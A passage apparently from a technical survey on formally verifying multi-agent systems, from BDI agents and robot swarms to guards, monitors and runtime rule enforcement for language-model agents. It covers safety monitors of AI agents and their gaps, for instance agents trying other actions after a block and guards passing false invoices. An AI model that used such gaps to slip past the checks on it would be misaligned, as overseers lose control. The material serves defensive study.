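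Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with a sender that transmits a single bit, 0 or 1, over a channel that may lose messages. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements continually. The sender has four local states and the receiver has three. That makes 12 combinations, not counting the state of the channel, and six of them can occur.

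In their model, once the sender receives an acknowledgement for a 0, it knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0. But the two never have common knowledge of the bit, which would mean that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. They lack it because the receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived.

#### Strategies

Ordinary temporal logic describes what happens in the runs of a system. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, also describes what particular agents can make happen. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F paid means that the group A has a strategy that guarantees eventual payment, whatever the other agents do.

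For an invoice over 1,000, ⟨⟨agent, staff⟩⟩F paid is true of the correct build, since the staff can approve the invoice and the agent can pay it. ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F paid is false of that build, because the staff can refuse, but becomes true after the programmer's mistake. ATL can describe the fault as a power the agent should not have, even if the agent never uses it in a particular run.

When an agent sees only part of the system, succeeding by lucky guesses should not count as having a strategy. For example, an agent that cannot see approvals might happen to pay exactly the approved invoices. MCMAS therefore lets the verifier require an agent to act the same way in all states that look the same to it. It also assumes that agents remember only what is in their local states. No algorithm can answer every ATL question about agents that see only part of the system but remember everything.

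ATL cannot express a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) extends MCMAS to strategy logic, which can express it. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) introduces a way to describe agents that exchange messages containing data, a logic of strategies and knowledge, and a model-checking algorithm for that logic. MCMAS already combined strategies with knowledge, so the main novelty seems to be the new way of describing agents. The paper demonstrates the method on one case study.

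### Proof without listing the states

A verifier can also prove a property by logical argument. At the start, the invoice agent has paid nothing, so the rule holds. The only plan that pays an invoice over 1,000 requires approval, and no plan withdraws an approval. So if the rule holds before a step, it still holds afterward. This argument works for any number of invoices, but it would fail at the faulty plan.

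Real programs need much longer arguments, in which people make mistakes, so researchers use software called a proof assistant to check each step. Alexander Birch Jensen has used one, Isabelle/HOL, to develop proofs for agents written in GOAL. In GOAL, an agent is a store of beliefs and goals with rules for choosing actions, much as in Gwendolen. Dennis and colleagues note that theorem proving can give stronger and more general results than model checking but generally takes a long time and requires highly skilled users.

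### What these proofs take for granted

Dennis and colleagues write that "any guarantees here are about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects." They prove that the agent never believes that something bad happens, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. They argue that it is most important to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

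In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, they also had to assume that its sensors are accurate, that it moves where it believes it moves, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the person might always be in a different square from the robot.

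They put such assumptions in the theorem itself, where a reader can see them, instead of hiding them in a detailed model of the world. This also lets researchers combine separate proofs. In the cruise-control example, AJPF proved that the car accelerates only when the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Other researchers had already proved, from equations for the cars' motion, that keeping such a distance prevents collisions. Together, the proofs cover both the agent's decision and the cars' motion, provided that the software correctly computes whether the distance is safe.

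*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) extends this idea to a whole robot. Each part has a contract that states its guarantees, and AJPF checks that the BDI agent meets its contract. The invoice system would need a similar contract for the accounting software. If that software recorded an approval that nobody had given, even a fully verified agent would pay the invoice, and its decision would be correct given its beliefs.

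An assumption can also be a probability. Webster and colleagues used PRISM to model the aircraft's sensor as detecting an approaching object only 95 per cent of the time. The probability that the aircraft always responded correctly fell to about 87 per cent. It is probably lower than 95 because one flight can involve several approaching objects, and the sensor has to detect them all. Developers also still need tests for questions about timing and the surroundings. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) is a recent paper on testing such agents in simulation.

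#### Whether the formula means what the sentence says

The specification is an assumption too, and even specialists can write one incorrectly. As printed, Webster and colleagues' AJPF formula for taxiing means that whenever the agent believes it is taxiing, it does not believe it has permission, which is nearly the opposite of the rule. This is probably a misprint, because their formula for SPIN does not have the same error.

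Dennis and colleagues say they proved that the lead satellite never believes it has put one satellite in two positions at once. Their printed formula requires only that a satellite on the left is not in both the middle and the right positions, so it would allow a satellite to be on the left and in the middle. This could be another misprint, and neither error shows that the agents were faulty. But to know what a checker proved, a reader needs the exact formula it was given rather than an English description of it.

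#### Which other agents the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues verify a group by checking its members separately and then combining the results, which keeps each check small. In the rescue example, a searching robot sends a message when it finds someone, and a lifting robot frees the person after it receives the message. AJPF can check each robot alone. Together, the two results show that the person will be freed if messages always arrive, which the researchers state as a further assumption.

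The researchers read the other agents' code to work out which messages an agent might receive. They note that their results therefore do not cover unknown agents, corrupted messages or malicious agents that send conflicting information. A company could use this method for a reader, a checker and a payer that it wrote itself, but not for suppliers' agents whose code it has never seen. The results also apply only to a fixed group of agents. The lead satellite was checked for messages from four named followers, so adding a fifth would require a new check.

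## Does a proof about a few agents hold for many?

A company whose business grows will want to add agents without redoing the proof each time. Checking each larger group from scratch soon becomes impossible because the number of joint states multiplies with every added agent, a problem researchers call state explosion. The invoice agent with four yes-or-no facts has 16 states, including those it never reaches. Ten independent copies, each with its own invoice, have 16 to the power 10 joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. Twenty-one copies have more than 10^25, the scale that Lomuscio and colleagues gave for current techniques.

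### Counting agents instead of listing them

If the copies are identical and the specification treats them all alike, a checker can record only how many agents are in each state, for example that three are waiting for approval. Ten identical agents can be spread over 16 states in 3,268,760 ways, which leaves the checker about three cases for every million joint states. This reduction is not enough for very large groups, because 1,000 agents can still be spread over the same states in about 8.6 × 10^32 ways.

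Abstraction discards more detail. Suppose the checker records only which of the 16 states contain at least one agent. That leaves 65,535 possible records, however many agents there are. But when an agent leaves the waiting state, the record doesn't show whether another agent is still there, so the checker has to try both cases. Some of the runs it explores may be impossible for any real group, so a counterexample may be a false alarm. If the abstract system never breaks the rule, though, no real group does either.

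### One question about every number of agents

Parameterised verification asks whether a property holds for every possible number of agents. The verifier writes one template, which gives an agent's states, actions and rules, and makes each agent a copy of it. If S(n) is the system with n copies and φ is a specification that mentions m agents, the question is whether

S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ m.

Checking systems of every possible size one by one would never end. The usual solution is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that a property proved for systems up to that size also holds for all larger ones.

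Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, describe a system in which any number of trains run on circular tracks that share a narrow tunnel. A traffic light turns red when a train enters the tunnel and green when it leaves. The specification is that a train in the tunnel always knows that no other train is there. The cutoff is 2 because the light returns to green after each train, whichever trains came before, so a system of two trains includes everything that might happen between any pair. The two-train system has 8 states, and the checker verified it in under 0.1 seconds. With 60 trains, direct checking covered 3.57 × 10^19 states and took about 22 minutes. With 80 trains, it did not finish within an hour.

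#### Why no method works for every system

No algorithm can answer the general question for every template. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof using Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each agent represents one cell of the tape. It stores the cell's symbol, whether the machine's reading head is there and, if so, what step the machine has reached. Agents pass the head to their left or right neighbours by sending messages.

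If the machine accepts its input, it has used only a finite number of cells, so a large enough group of agents reaches the accepting state. If the machine never accepts, no group does. An algorithm that could always answer the question about agents could therefore tell whether any Turing machine accepts its input, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Each agent is tiny, so the difficulty comes from having unlimited numbers of them in a fixed order.

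The agents need identities to know who their neighbours are. Esparza explains that without identities, an algorithm can always decide whether some agent reaches an unsafe state, even if agents can broadcast messages to all the others. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, surveys other restrictions that help. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) considers agents arranged in a tree, as when an orchestrator delegates to workers that delegate in turn. The table gives some of the results.

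| How the agents interact | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They pass a token round a ring, and the token carries no data | Cutoff between 2 and 5, depending on the specification | Bloem and colleagues |
| They pass a token that carries data | No general algorithm | Bloem and colleagues |
| An agent may act if at least one other is in a certain state | Cutoff of the number of template states plus 2 | Bloem and colleagues |
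| They have no identities and lock a shared store before using it | An algorithm exists, but its memory use can grow exponentially with the template | Esparza |
| They have no identities and broadcast to everyone | An algorithm exists, but its running time can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials | Esparza |
| They communicate along the branches of a tree | No general algorithm, even for safety | *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* |

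For the 16-state invoice agent, the third row would give a cutoff of 18. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) reports that every system has a cutoff for any single safety property (a property that something bad never happens), but the number may be too large to use. In one of its examples, an agent can reach a certain state only if at least 16 copies are running, so someone who tested every group of up to 15 would never see it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also prove that some systems have no single cutoff that works for a whole set of specifications.

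### A robot swarm that fails at every size above two

The alpha algorithm is a set of rules meant to keep a swarm of robots together. Each robot has a short-range wireless sensor and counts as connected when enough robots are within range. A connected robot moves forward. If it loses its connection, it turns round and moves forward until it is connected again, then makes a random 90-degree turn and continues forward. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) asked whether each robot always knows that it will be connected infinitely often, which would mean that no robot gets lost for good.

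They assume the robots are identical and relatively simple, and that each interacts with the others and with its environment. A robot may act at its own pace or become inactive while the rest continue, and nobody needs to know the number of robots in advance. The environment has to be finite, and here it is a 5-by-5 grid whose opposite edges join up. The sensor has a range of one square. The paper sets the threshold for being connected at two robots, but its counterexample treats a pair travelling together as connected, so the count probably includes the robot itself.

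The method has three steps:

1. Check an abstract system that stands for swarms of every size. If the property holds there, it holds for all of them. In this case it failed, which might have been a false alarm.
2. Look for a cutoff by comparing a real swarm of two robots, then three, and so on, with an abstract system built from one robot fewer. A swarm's size is a cutoff if the swarm can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the abstract system and extra robots cannot block it.
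3. Check every real swarm up to the cutoff.

The search in the second step may never end. For the alpha algorithm, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of 3. The property fails for a single robot, which has nothing to connect to, and holds for two. It fails for three robots, a system with 177,243 states, and because 3 is the cutoff, it also fails for every larger swarm.

In the counterexample, two robots set off east and stay connected, so they keep going east. The third sets off west, loses its connection, turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. Earlier researchers had found that three robots could fail, but more robots might have fixed the problem. The cutoff rules that out. Direct checking could not have settled the question, and it ran out of time at seven robots.

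The result applies to one grid size and one sensor range, with no rules for avoiding collisions. It shows only that every larger swarm has at least one run in which a robot gets lost, and such runs might be rare.

### Whether language-model agents meet the assumptions

Instances of one language model share the same weights, like copies of a template, but each agent's state also includes its context, which can hold an enormous number of different texts. That number is finite, so a formula such as "template states plus 2" still gives a cutoff, but the cutoff is far larger than any group of agents that could exist. The reader, checker and payer also have different prompts and tools, so they need three templates. Bloem and colleagues allow for several templates, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 method handles only one. Agents may also acquire identities, as they did on the message board in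 the Hugging Face incident, where at least one used a name of its own. A proof that relies on agents being anonymous would not cover such agents.

Most of these results also assume a small, fixed set of messages, but language-model agents write free text, which may contain any supplier's name or amount. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) considers identical programs that handle data from an infinite range of values. No algorithm solves every case of one version of the problem, even with only two shared storage slots and two private ones. Real messages have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, but too many for this to help much. Developers could restrict agents to messages such as "matches the order" and "does not match", but the agents would then lose much of the flexibility that made developers choose a language model.

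The third assumption, closed membership, still allows the group to grow. Parameterised verification is designed for groups of unknown size, so a company can add more payers under the same proof. But every new agent must be a copy of a template that the proof covers. A supplier's agent is not such a copy, and the company cannot make it one.

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the method to agents that contain a small neural network. It studies a game in which a colony needs guarding. An agent loses two points of health when it guards and regains one when it rests, but if no agent guards, they all lose three. The network determines whether an agent is willing to guard, and hand-written rules determine everything else.

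The study checked whether any two agents could both still be alive after a given number of steps. For three to five steps, this is impossible in a colony of two but possible in any colony of three or more. Three is therefore an "emergence threshold", a much more exact use of the term than in the disputed claims about simulated towns. However, the network has only two hidden layers of four neurons each, and the proofs cover only a few steps. Even so, direct checks of six agents over four or five steps ran for more than an hour. The study shows that the two kinds of verification can work together, but not that they will scale to language models, which have billions of parameters.

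### Ten safe payers and one overdrawn account

Even a perfect proof about each agent may leave out a limit that applies to the group. Suppose the company has ten payers that draw on a shared account. Each has a verified limit of 1,000 a day, and the account may lose no more than 5,000 a day. If every payer spends its full allowance, the account loses 10,000, although no payer has broken its own limit. A more thorough proof about any one payer would not reveal the problem. A check of the whole system with five payers would also miss it, because it takes at least six to exceed the account's limit.

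Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with this by giving each part of the system a contract that lists assumptions about the other parts and guarantees about its own behavior. The verifier proves that each part meets its guarantees whenever its assumptions hold, and then that the other parts' guarantees imply those assumptions.

The simplest fix is to lower each payer's limit to 500. The account is then safe as long as there are at most ten payers. Someone has to state and enforce that assumption, because an eleventh payer could bring the total to 5,500. The lower limit also blocks payments the account could cover. A payer with a bill for 800 cannot pay it, even on a day when the others spend nothing.

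A better design adds a small program that manages the budget. A payer has to reserve money before spending it, and two contracts cover the arrangement:

- The payer promises never to spend more than it has reserved. It may rely on the budget program to keep an accurate record of its reservations.
- The budget program promises never to let the day's total reservations exceed 5,000. It may rely on the payers to spend only what they have reserved.

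Each contract relies on the other, so the proof avoids circular reasoning by going one step at a time. At the start of the day, the payers have reserved and spent nothing. Suppose at some later moment they have spent no more than they have reserved, and have reserved no more than 5,000. If the next step is a reservation, the budget program rejects it if it would take the total over 5,000. If the next step is a payment, it uses money that the payer has already reserved. Both conditions still hold after the step, so they hold all day. The argument doesn't depend on the number of payers, so it works for ten or a thousand.

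The budget program has to check and record each request in one indivisible step. Suppose the payers have reserved 4,600 and two of them ask for 400 at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before recording either, it may grant both and take the total to 5,400. The payers must also have no other route to the bank. Even then, the contracts don't ensure that bills get paid, because a payer could reserve 1,000, crash and leave the money unused. The company would need a further rule that returns unspent reservations after a certain time.

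#### Other ways for a group to fail

The payers are one case of the warning by Reid and colleagues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. In their report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, they identify six ways in which a group can fail, even when one organisation controls every agent:

- Errors spread from one agent to the next.
- Agents misunderstand each other or lose information.
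- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes instead of checking them.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Agents pursue sensible individual goals that lead to a bad result overall.

The shared account is closest to the last of these. The budget program fixes it but doesn't address most of the others. If a false bank account number spreads from the reader to all ten payers, they could send the full 5,000 to a thief without breaking either contract. Someone could write a contract to prevent that too, but only after thinking of the possibility. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simulations to limited use, and combining several kinds of evidence, which could reveal a failure that nobody had specified.

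Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, apply the argument to alignment, which means making a model act in line with human intentions and values. They argue that most methods align one agent at a time, while a responsible system needs agreement across the whole group. For example, two well-aligned driving agents may respond differently to an alert to "slow down due to road conditions". In a planning task, the result may depend on which agent proposes a solution first. In their own judgement, none of the ten kinds of application they rated had adequate safeguards against attack.

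Hu and colleagues are right that aligning each agent is not enough, but getting the agents to agree would not be enough either. The ten payers could understand each other perfectly, agree that every bill is due, and still overdraw the account because they have no record of the total. Hu and colleagues also call for measurable guarantees and propose adding formal verification to an extended BDI design, but their position paper does not test the proposal.

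### Whether abler models will remove the problem

*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, a post by a verification researcher on kirancodes.me, argues that theorems about distributed systems limit any group of agents, however intelligent they are. It responds to the expectation among some researchers that coordination failures will disappear as models improve, a view it sums up as advice to "just wait a few months".

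The post's example is a team of agents writing an app to track recipes. Many different programs would satisfy this vague request, so the agents have to write parts that all fit the same one. The post treats this as a consensus problem, in which separate agents have to settle on the same choice, and applies a theorem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published in 1985. In the post's wording, if messages can take arbitrarily long and at least one agent may crash, no deterministic protocol can ensure that all the working agents reach consensus in bounded time.

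Suppose several checkers in different offices must all make the same choice about an invoice, either "pay" or "reject", and one stops replying. The others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever for a reply, but if they go ahead without one, the silent checker may already have acted on the opposite choice. Being more intelligent would not help them, because the information they need has not arrived. The receiver in Lomuscio and colleagues' example had the same problem with its acknowledgement.

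The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement in every possible run, but it does not mean that agents will usually fail to agree. Its assumptions also leave several ways round it. As the post notes, engineers can limit delays and treat an agent as failed once the limit has passed, or add a failure detector, a component that reports which agents still seem to be working. The theorem also applies only to deterministic protocols, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that protocols with random choices can reach agreement with probability 1. Language models usually sample their output at random, but that alone does not turn their conversation into such a protocol.

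Useful proofs about particular protocols are also still possible despite the theorem. *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, gives an automatic procedure for checking consensus protocols in swarms of any size.

#### How well the theorem fits language-model agents

The post makes a reasonable case that the assumptions can apply. An agent may not read a message until it has finished a long tool call, and it can in effect crash by starting a command that never ends. But a scaffold can stop any tool call after ten minutes, which limits the delays. A company could also let one program make each decision. The post objects that when a supervisor merges the agents' work, conflicts waste some of it. This is a real drawback, but it doesn't mean the agents failed to agree.

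The post's evidence is weaker than its logic. The post describes agents that keep reversing each other's design decisions. This can happen even when every message arrives without delay and no agent crashes, so the theorem does not explain it. A better model might well also detect the loop and stop.

The post also uses a 1982 theorem about "Byzantine" agents, which may behave in any way, including sending false messages. An agent that misreads the request counts as Byzantine in the post, which gives two conflicting versions of the theorem's limit on the number of faulty agents. With ten agents, one version allows at most two to be faulty, and the other allows three, which is the standard result. Better models can't change that limit, but they can stay within it by misreading fewer requests, which gives some support to the advice to wait. The post recommends reducing misreadings through tests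 and other outside checks.

There is little direct evidence either way. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which adding more capable agents made a group perform worse, but one result from earlier models doesn't show how later ones will behave. More capable models will probably misunderstand each other less and recover from more mistakes. They could still lack information that only another agent has. One of the ten payers might see the danger to the account and ask for a shared record of spending, but until it gets one, it cannot know what the other nine have paid.

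## What can be proved when an agent's decisions come from a language model?

The proofs about BDI agents and robot swarms start from rules that a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote the rules by which a language model decides to pay an invoice. What a verifier can prove about a language-model agent therefore depends on whether the agent's boundary includes the model's weights or only the scaffold.

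### Proofs that include the weights

*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that a trained network carries out a long but exact calculation, so in principle people can prove things about it. A common goal is robustness, which means that small changes to an input never change the answer. The verifier replaces a single input with a range and works out the possible outputs layer by layer. Suppose one artificial neuron computes 2x − y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so one calculation covers infinitely many inputs.

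The ranges become less precise with each layer. If two neurons both output the same value x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. But a verifier that tracks only each neuron's range has to allow for anything from −0.2 to 0.2. To narrow the range, it can split the problem into cases, such as one where a certain neuron outputs zero and one where it doesn't. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion.

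Researchers compare verification tools at a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that 8 teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Speed and scale are still the main concerns in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Some recent work, including Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, deals with transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) uses methods developed for training large models on many processors at once. According to the lecture notes, verification has to scale to networks with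 millions of parameters. Large language models have billions, and researchers are still far from proving that a useful property of one holds for all the text it might receive.

#### The number of possible inputs

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only feed text to a language model and look at the output may, in the worst case, have to try every input. That is impossible for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 100,000 positions, which has 100,000^100,000 = 10^500,000 possible full contexts.

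A verifier can cover infinitely many inputs at once, as the calculation with ranges did, but it needs a compact description of them that it can use in a proof, such as a grammar. It could consider only invoices that put a supplier, a number and an amount into a fixed template, but suppliers' emails follow no such template.

Developers could instead train the model so that a small change in its input can cause only a small change in its output. This would give a single guarantee that covers every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such training reduces accuracy and yields guarantees too weak to justify the loss. A useful model's output sometimes has to change a lot when its input changes slightly, as when "approved" becomes "not approved".

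#### The missing specification

Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would need a precise statement of what the model should do. The lecture notes say of writing such a statement, "And if we could, we probably would not need a neural network anymore." The company uses a language model to read invoices because nobody can write an exact rule for handling every email a supplier might send.

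Some narrower properties are easy to state, such as that the model never requests a payment over 1,000 unless its context contains a record of approval. But a few lines of ordinary code can check each request for this, which is far easier than proving it from billions of weights. A proof about the weights would be most valuable for judgements such as whether an invoice is genuine, but nobody has a specification for those judgements.

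A proof would also apply to only one set of weights. A company that rents a model usually cannot inspect the weights, and it would need a new proof whenever the provider replaced them.

### Whether randomness is the obstacle

Model checkers routinely handle choice and chance. In the small BDI example, the checker followed every possible step from each state, and Webster and colleagues gave PRISM a model of an aircraft sensor that sometimes missed things. If a hand-written payer tossed a coin to decide which of two approved invoices to pay first, a checker would examine both orders and find that the company's rule held in each. Randomness alone therefore doesn't explain why language models are hard to verify, although people often say it does, and Dantas and colleagues write that the models' stochastic nature breaks the assumptions of classical verification.

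Removing the randomness would not make a language model easy to verify either. Even if developers set the software always to pick the most probable token, the same input may produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes this to servers processing requests in batches, whose size varies with how busy the server is (quoted in Willison, 2025). The batch size can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, and the order matters because computers round as they go. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.1) − 1,000 gives 0, while (1,000 − 1,000) + 0.1 gives 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is picked, and the text after it may then differ too. The lab released code meant to make the results independent of batch size.

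Reproducible output lets an engineer replay the run in which the payer made a bad payment. But there would still be 10 to the power 500,000 contexts, each with one fixed reply, and changing a single word in an email could still change the reply in a way nobody had predicted. The verifier lacks a compact, known transition relation. The BDI agent's few plans showed what could follow each state. A language model's weights and sampling software also determine what can follow, but nobody has a short description of which contexts lead to a payment.

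Randomness affects which claims about a model can be true. In the simplest form of sampling, every token has some probability, however small, so the model could write any tool call. The claim that it never requests an unapproved payment is then strictly false. A verifier has to make a claim about the probability of such a request instead, or rely on a check outside the model.

One way to get a compact transition relation is to estimate it from records of an agent's past behaviour. ProbGuard, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues survey, uses such records to build a model with a limited number of states and estimate the probability of each step between states. It can then calculate how likely a violation is. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65 per cent, while the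 agents still completed about 80 per cent of their tasks. The calculation may be exact for the estimated model, but the estimate could be badly wrong about situations that the records don't include.

### Proofs that let the model request anything

A verifier can avoid analyzing the model's weights by assuming that the model might request anything at any time. AgentVerify, another system in the survey, does this by treating the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside a small state machine.

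In the invoice system, the company could put a guard between the payer and the bank. The guard is a short program that receives every payment request. It allows the payment if the amount is at most 1,000, or if the accounting software shows that a staff member has approved that invoice for that amount. It blocks every other request.

Three facts about each invoice matter here: whether it is over the limit, whether a person has approved it, and whether the payer has paid it. Together they give eight possible states. Suppose the language model can request payment and staff can approve the invoice at any time. Starting from an unpaid, unapproved invoice, whether or not it is over the limit, a model checker reaches seven of the eight states. It never reaches the state where an invoice over the limit is paid without approval, so the rule holds in every run.

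This proof holds for any model, any prompt and any email. A claim that the finance director has already approved the invoice may mislead the model, but the guard checks only the accounting software. The proof assumes that the guard is the only route to the bank, that the model cannot write to the approval record, and that the record is accurate. These assumptions concern ordinary code and permissions, which people know how to check.

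The proof assumes that the model might request anything, so it cannot rely on the model's good behavior. Without the guard, the checker would report that the system can break the rule, even if the model had refused every improper payment in a million trials. The verifier also cannot prove that approved invoices eventually get paid, because the model might never request the payments. The company could have ordinary code pay every approved invoice, but then the model would no longer decide whether to pay them.

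The guard also cannot check whether an invoice is genuine. If a supplier bills 900 for goods that nobody ordered, the guard allows the payment because it is under the limit. If a manager approves a false invoice for 4,000 after reading a mistaken summary, the guard allows that too, because the approval is valid. The company loses money both times, although the system has followed the rule. Checking invoices against the company's orders would help, but the check would only be as reliable as the order records. A second language model might catch many false invoices, but it could not prove that an invoice is genuine.

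#### Checking a workflow before it runs

When programmers fix the order of the steps in advance, a verifier can examine the whole workflow before anyone uses it. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts a graph of the steps from programs written with any of four common agent frameworks, then checks it for structural defects and for paths that break a stated policy. It found structural defects in 27 per cent of the 18 workflows tested, and 55 per cent failed a policy that required a human check. It took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. The sample is small, but the result suggests that developers can easily leave out a rule like the company's, and that a quick check can find the omission.

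This method doesn't work when the model decides its steps as it goes, because there is no complete graph to examine. Researchers can instead ask the model for its whole plan first and check that plan. According to Dantas and colleagues, the verified systems of this kind handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a long programming task may take hundreds.

#### How well enforcement works in tests

Runtime enforcement can handle plans that change because it checks each action just before it happens. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec, the rule language by Wang and colleagues, prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents in physical settings. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. Even perfect enforcement can allow an unsafe action that no rule describes.

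Kamath and colleagues enforce rules while the model is still writing its tool call. Their software translates the rules into logic. A solver, which is a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true, then rules out text that would break the rules. In tests on retail and airline tasks, GPT-5's compliance rate rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 77.4 to 100 per cent. GPT-5 also completed more of its tasks, 70.6 per cent instead of 66.1, because the method steers the model towards a permitted action instead of only blocking a forbidden one.

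Blocking alone did much worse in a study by Dantas and colleagues, who call this result their most consequential finding. In simulated customer-service tasks, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked an unsafe action, the agents often tried others and never finished the task. This gap is a good reason to judge whole tasks rather than single actions, as Dantas and colleagues prefer. The exact figures may not apply to current systems, because the study used two fairly small open models, which might have failed many of these tasks anyway. No other team has replicated the results.

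Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to this finding and to the main claims about AgentProof, ProbGuard and full compliance with rules, largely because each rests on only one or two studies. The tests do agree with the reasoning in the invoice example that a guard can reliably prevent what its rules forbid, but the task may still go wrong.

#### Rules that mean the wrong thing

A guard's rules must be in a precise form, and companies with hundreds of written policies may want a language model to translate them. When models translate English into temporal logic, more than 90 per cent of the formulas are well formed, but Dantas and colleagues report that between 44 and 86 per cent have the right meaning, depending on how the translation tool handles ambiguous wording.

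For example, a model might translate the company's rule as

G((paid and over) implies F approved).

This formula is well formed and looks reasonable, but F means "eventually", so it allows the payer to pay 4,000 today and get approval next week. A careful person can spot the mistake in a single rule. With hundreds of rules, someone would have to review every translation or test each formula on short runs where the right answer is obvious.

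Language models can also mistranslate the plan that the checker examines. In one study in the survey, GPT-5 turned plans written in English into formal models, and a checker then decided whether each plan met its specification. The verdicts scored 96.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. This is good evidence that the method is accurate, but it doesn't prove that any particular plan meets its specification, because nobody had verified that the formal models meant the same as the plans.

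### Checking what agents say to each other

Older agent languages had defined message types, which made conversations easier to verify. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026), in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, propose to recover some of this structure from conversations with language models. A verifying agent questions the language-model agent, or watches it talk to a person, and records three kinds of move: opening a topic, asserting something, and closing. Each assertion consists of a conclusion and the reasons for it. A translation function turns the assertions into logical rules, and the verifier checks whether

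Σ_P ∪ Σ_D ∪ Σ_V ⊬ ⊥.

Here Σ_P contains the rules of the conversation, Σ_D the rules extracted from what the agents said, and Σ_V the properties to verify. The formula means that no contradiction follows from the three together.

Suppose the reader in the invoice system asserts that the invoice is approved because the supplier's email says it is, and then that the payer should pay because the invoice is approved. Together, these assertions imply that the payer should pay because of the supplier's email. If Σ_V includes the rule that a supplier's email must never be enough to justify payment, the verifier finds a contradiction and the check fails, which could catch the bad reasoning before the payer sends any money.

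Nieves and colleagues assume the translation, which is the difficult step, and list a reliable method for it as an open challenge. The errors that Dantas and colleagues report in translating requirements suggest how hard it may be. The check also covers only the conversation that took place. Nieves and colleagues warn that an agent that has followed a protocol so far may not continue to do so, and they suggest that future tools could explore the possible continuations. A reader that consistently reports a false amount would also pass, because the check tests for consistency rather than truth. The paper's title claims much more than the paper demonstrates, since it reports no experiments.

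#### A check on negotiations

The translation problem largely disappears if agents have to use messages with fixed fields. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) designs such messages for Agent2Agent, a standard for communication between agents that Google announced in 2025. The standard covers how messages travel but not whether a negotiation makes sense, so Albayaydh and Zhao add a program that checks each message before delivering it. For example, it checks that the turn number has gone up by one, that the deadline hasn't changed, and that the agents are not dividing more than the total available. The program returns invalid messages to the sender. If a message is valid but suspicious, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one, the program delivers it with a note.

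Albayaydh and Zhao tested it on a bargaining task in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent values the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other agent has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, they score 400 points in total. An even split seems fair but yields only 300, an efficiency of 75 per cent. They ran each arrangement 30 times with each of two Llama models.

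| Model | Messages | Reached agreement | Average efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed fields | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed fields, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
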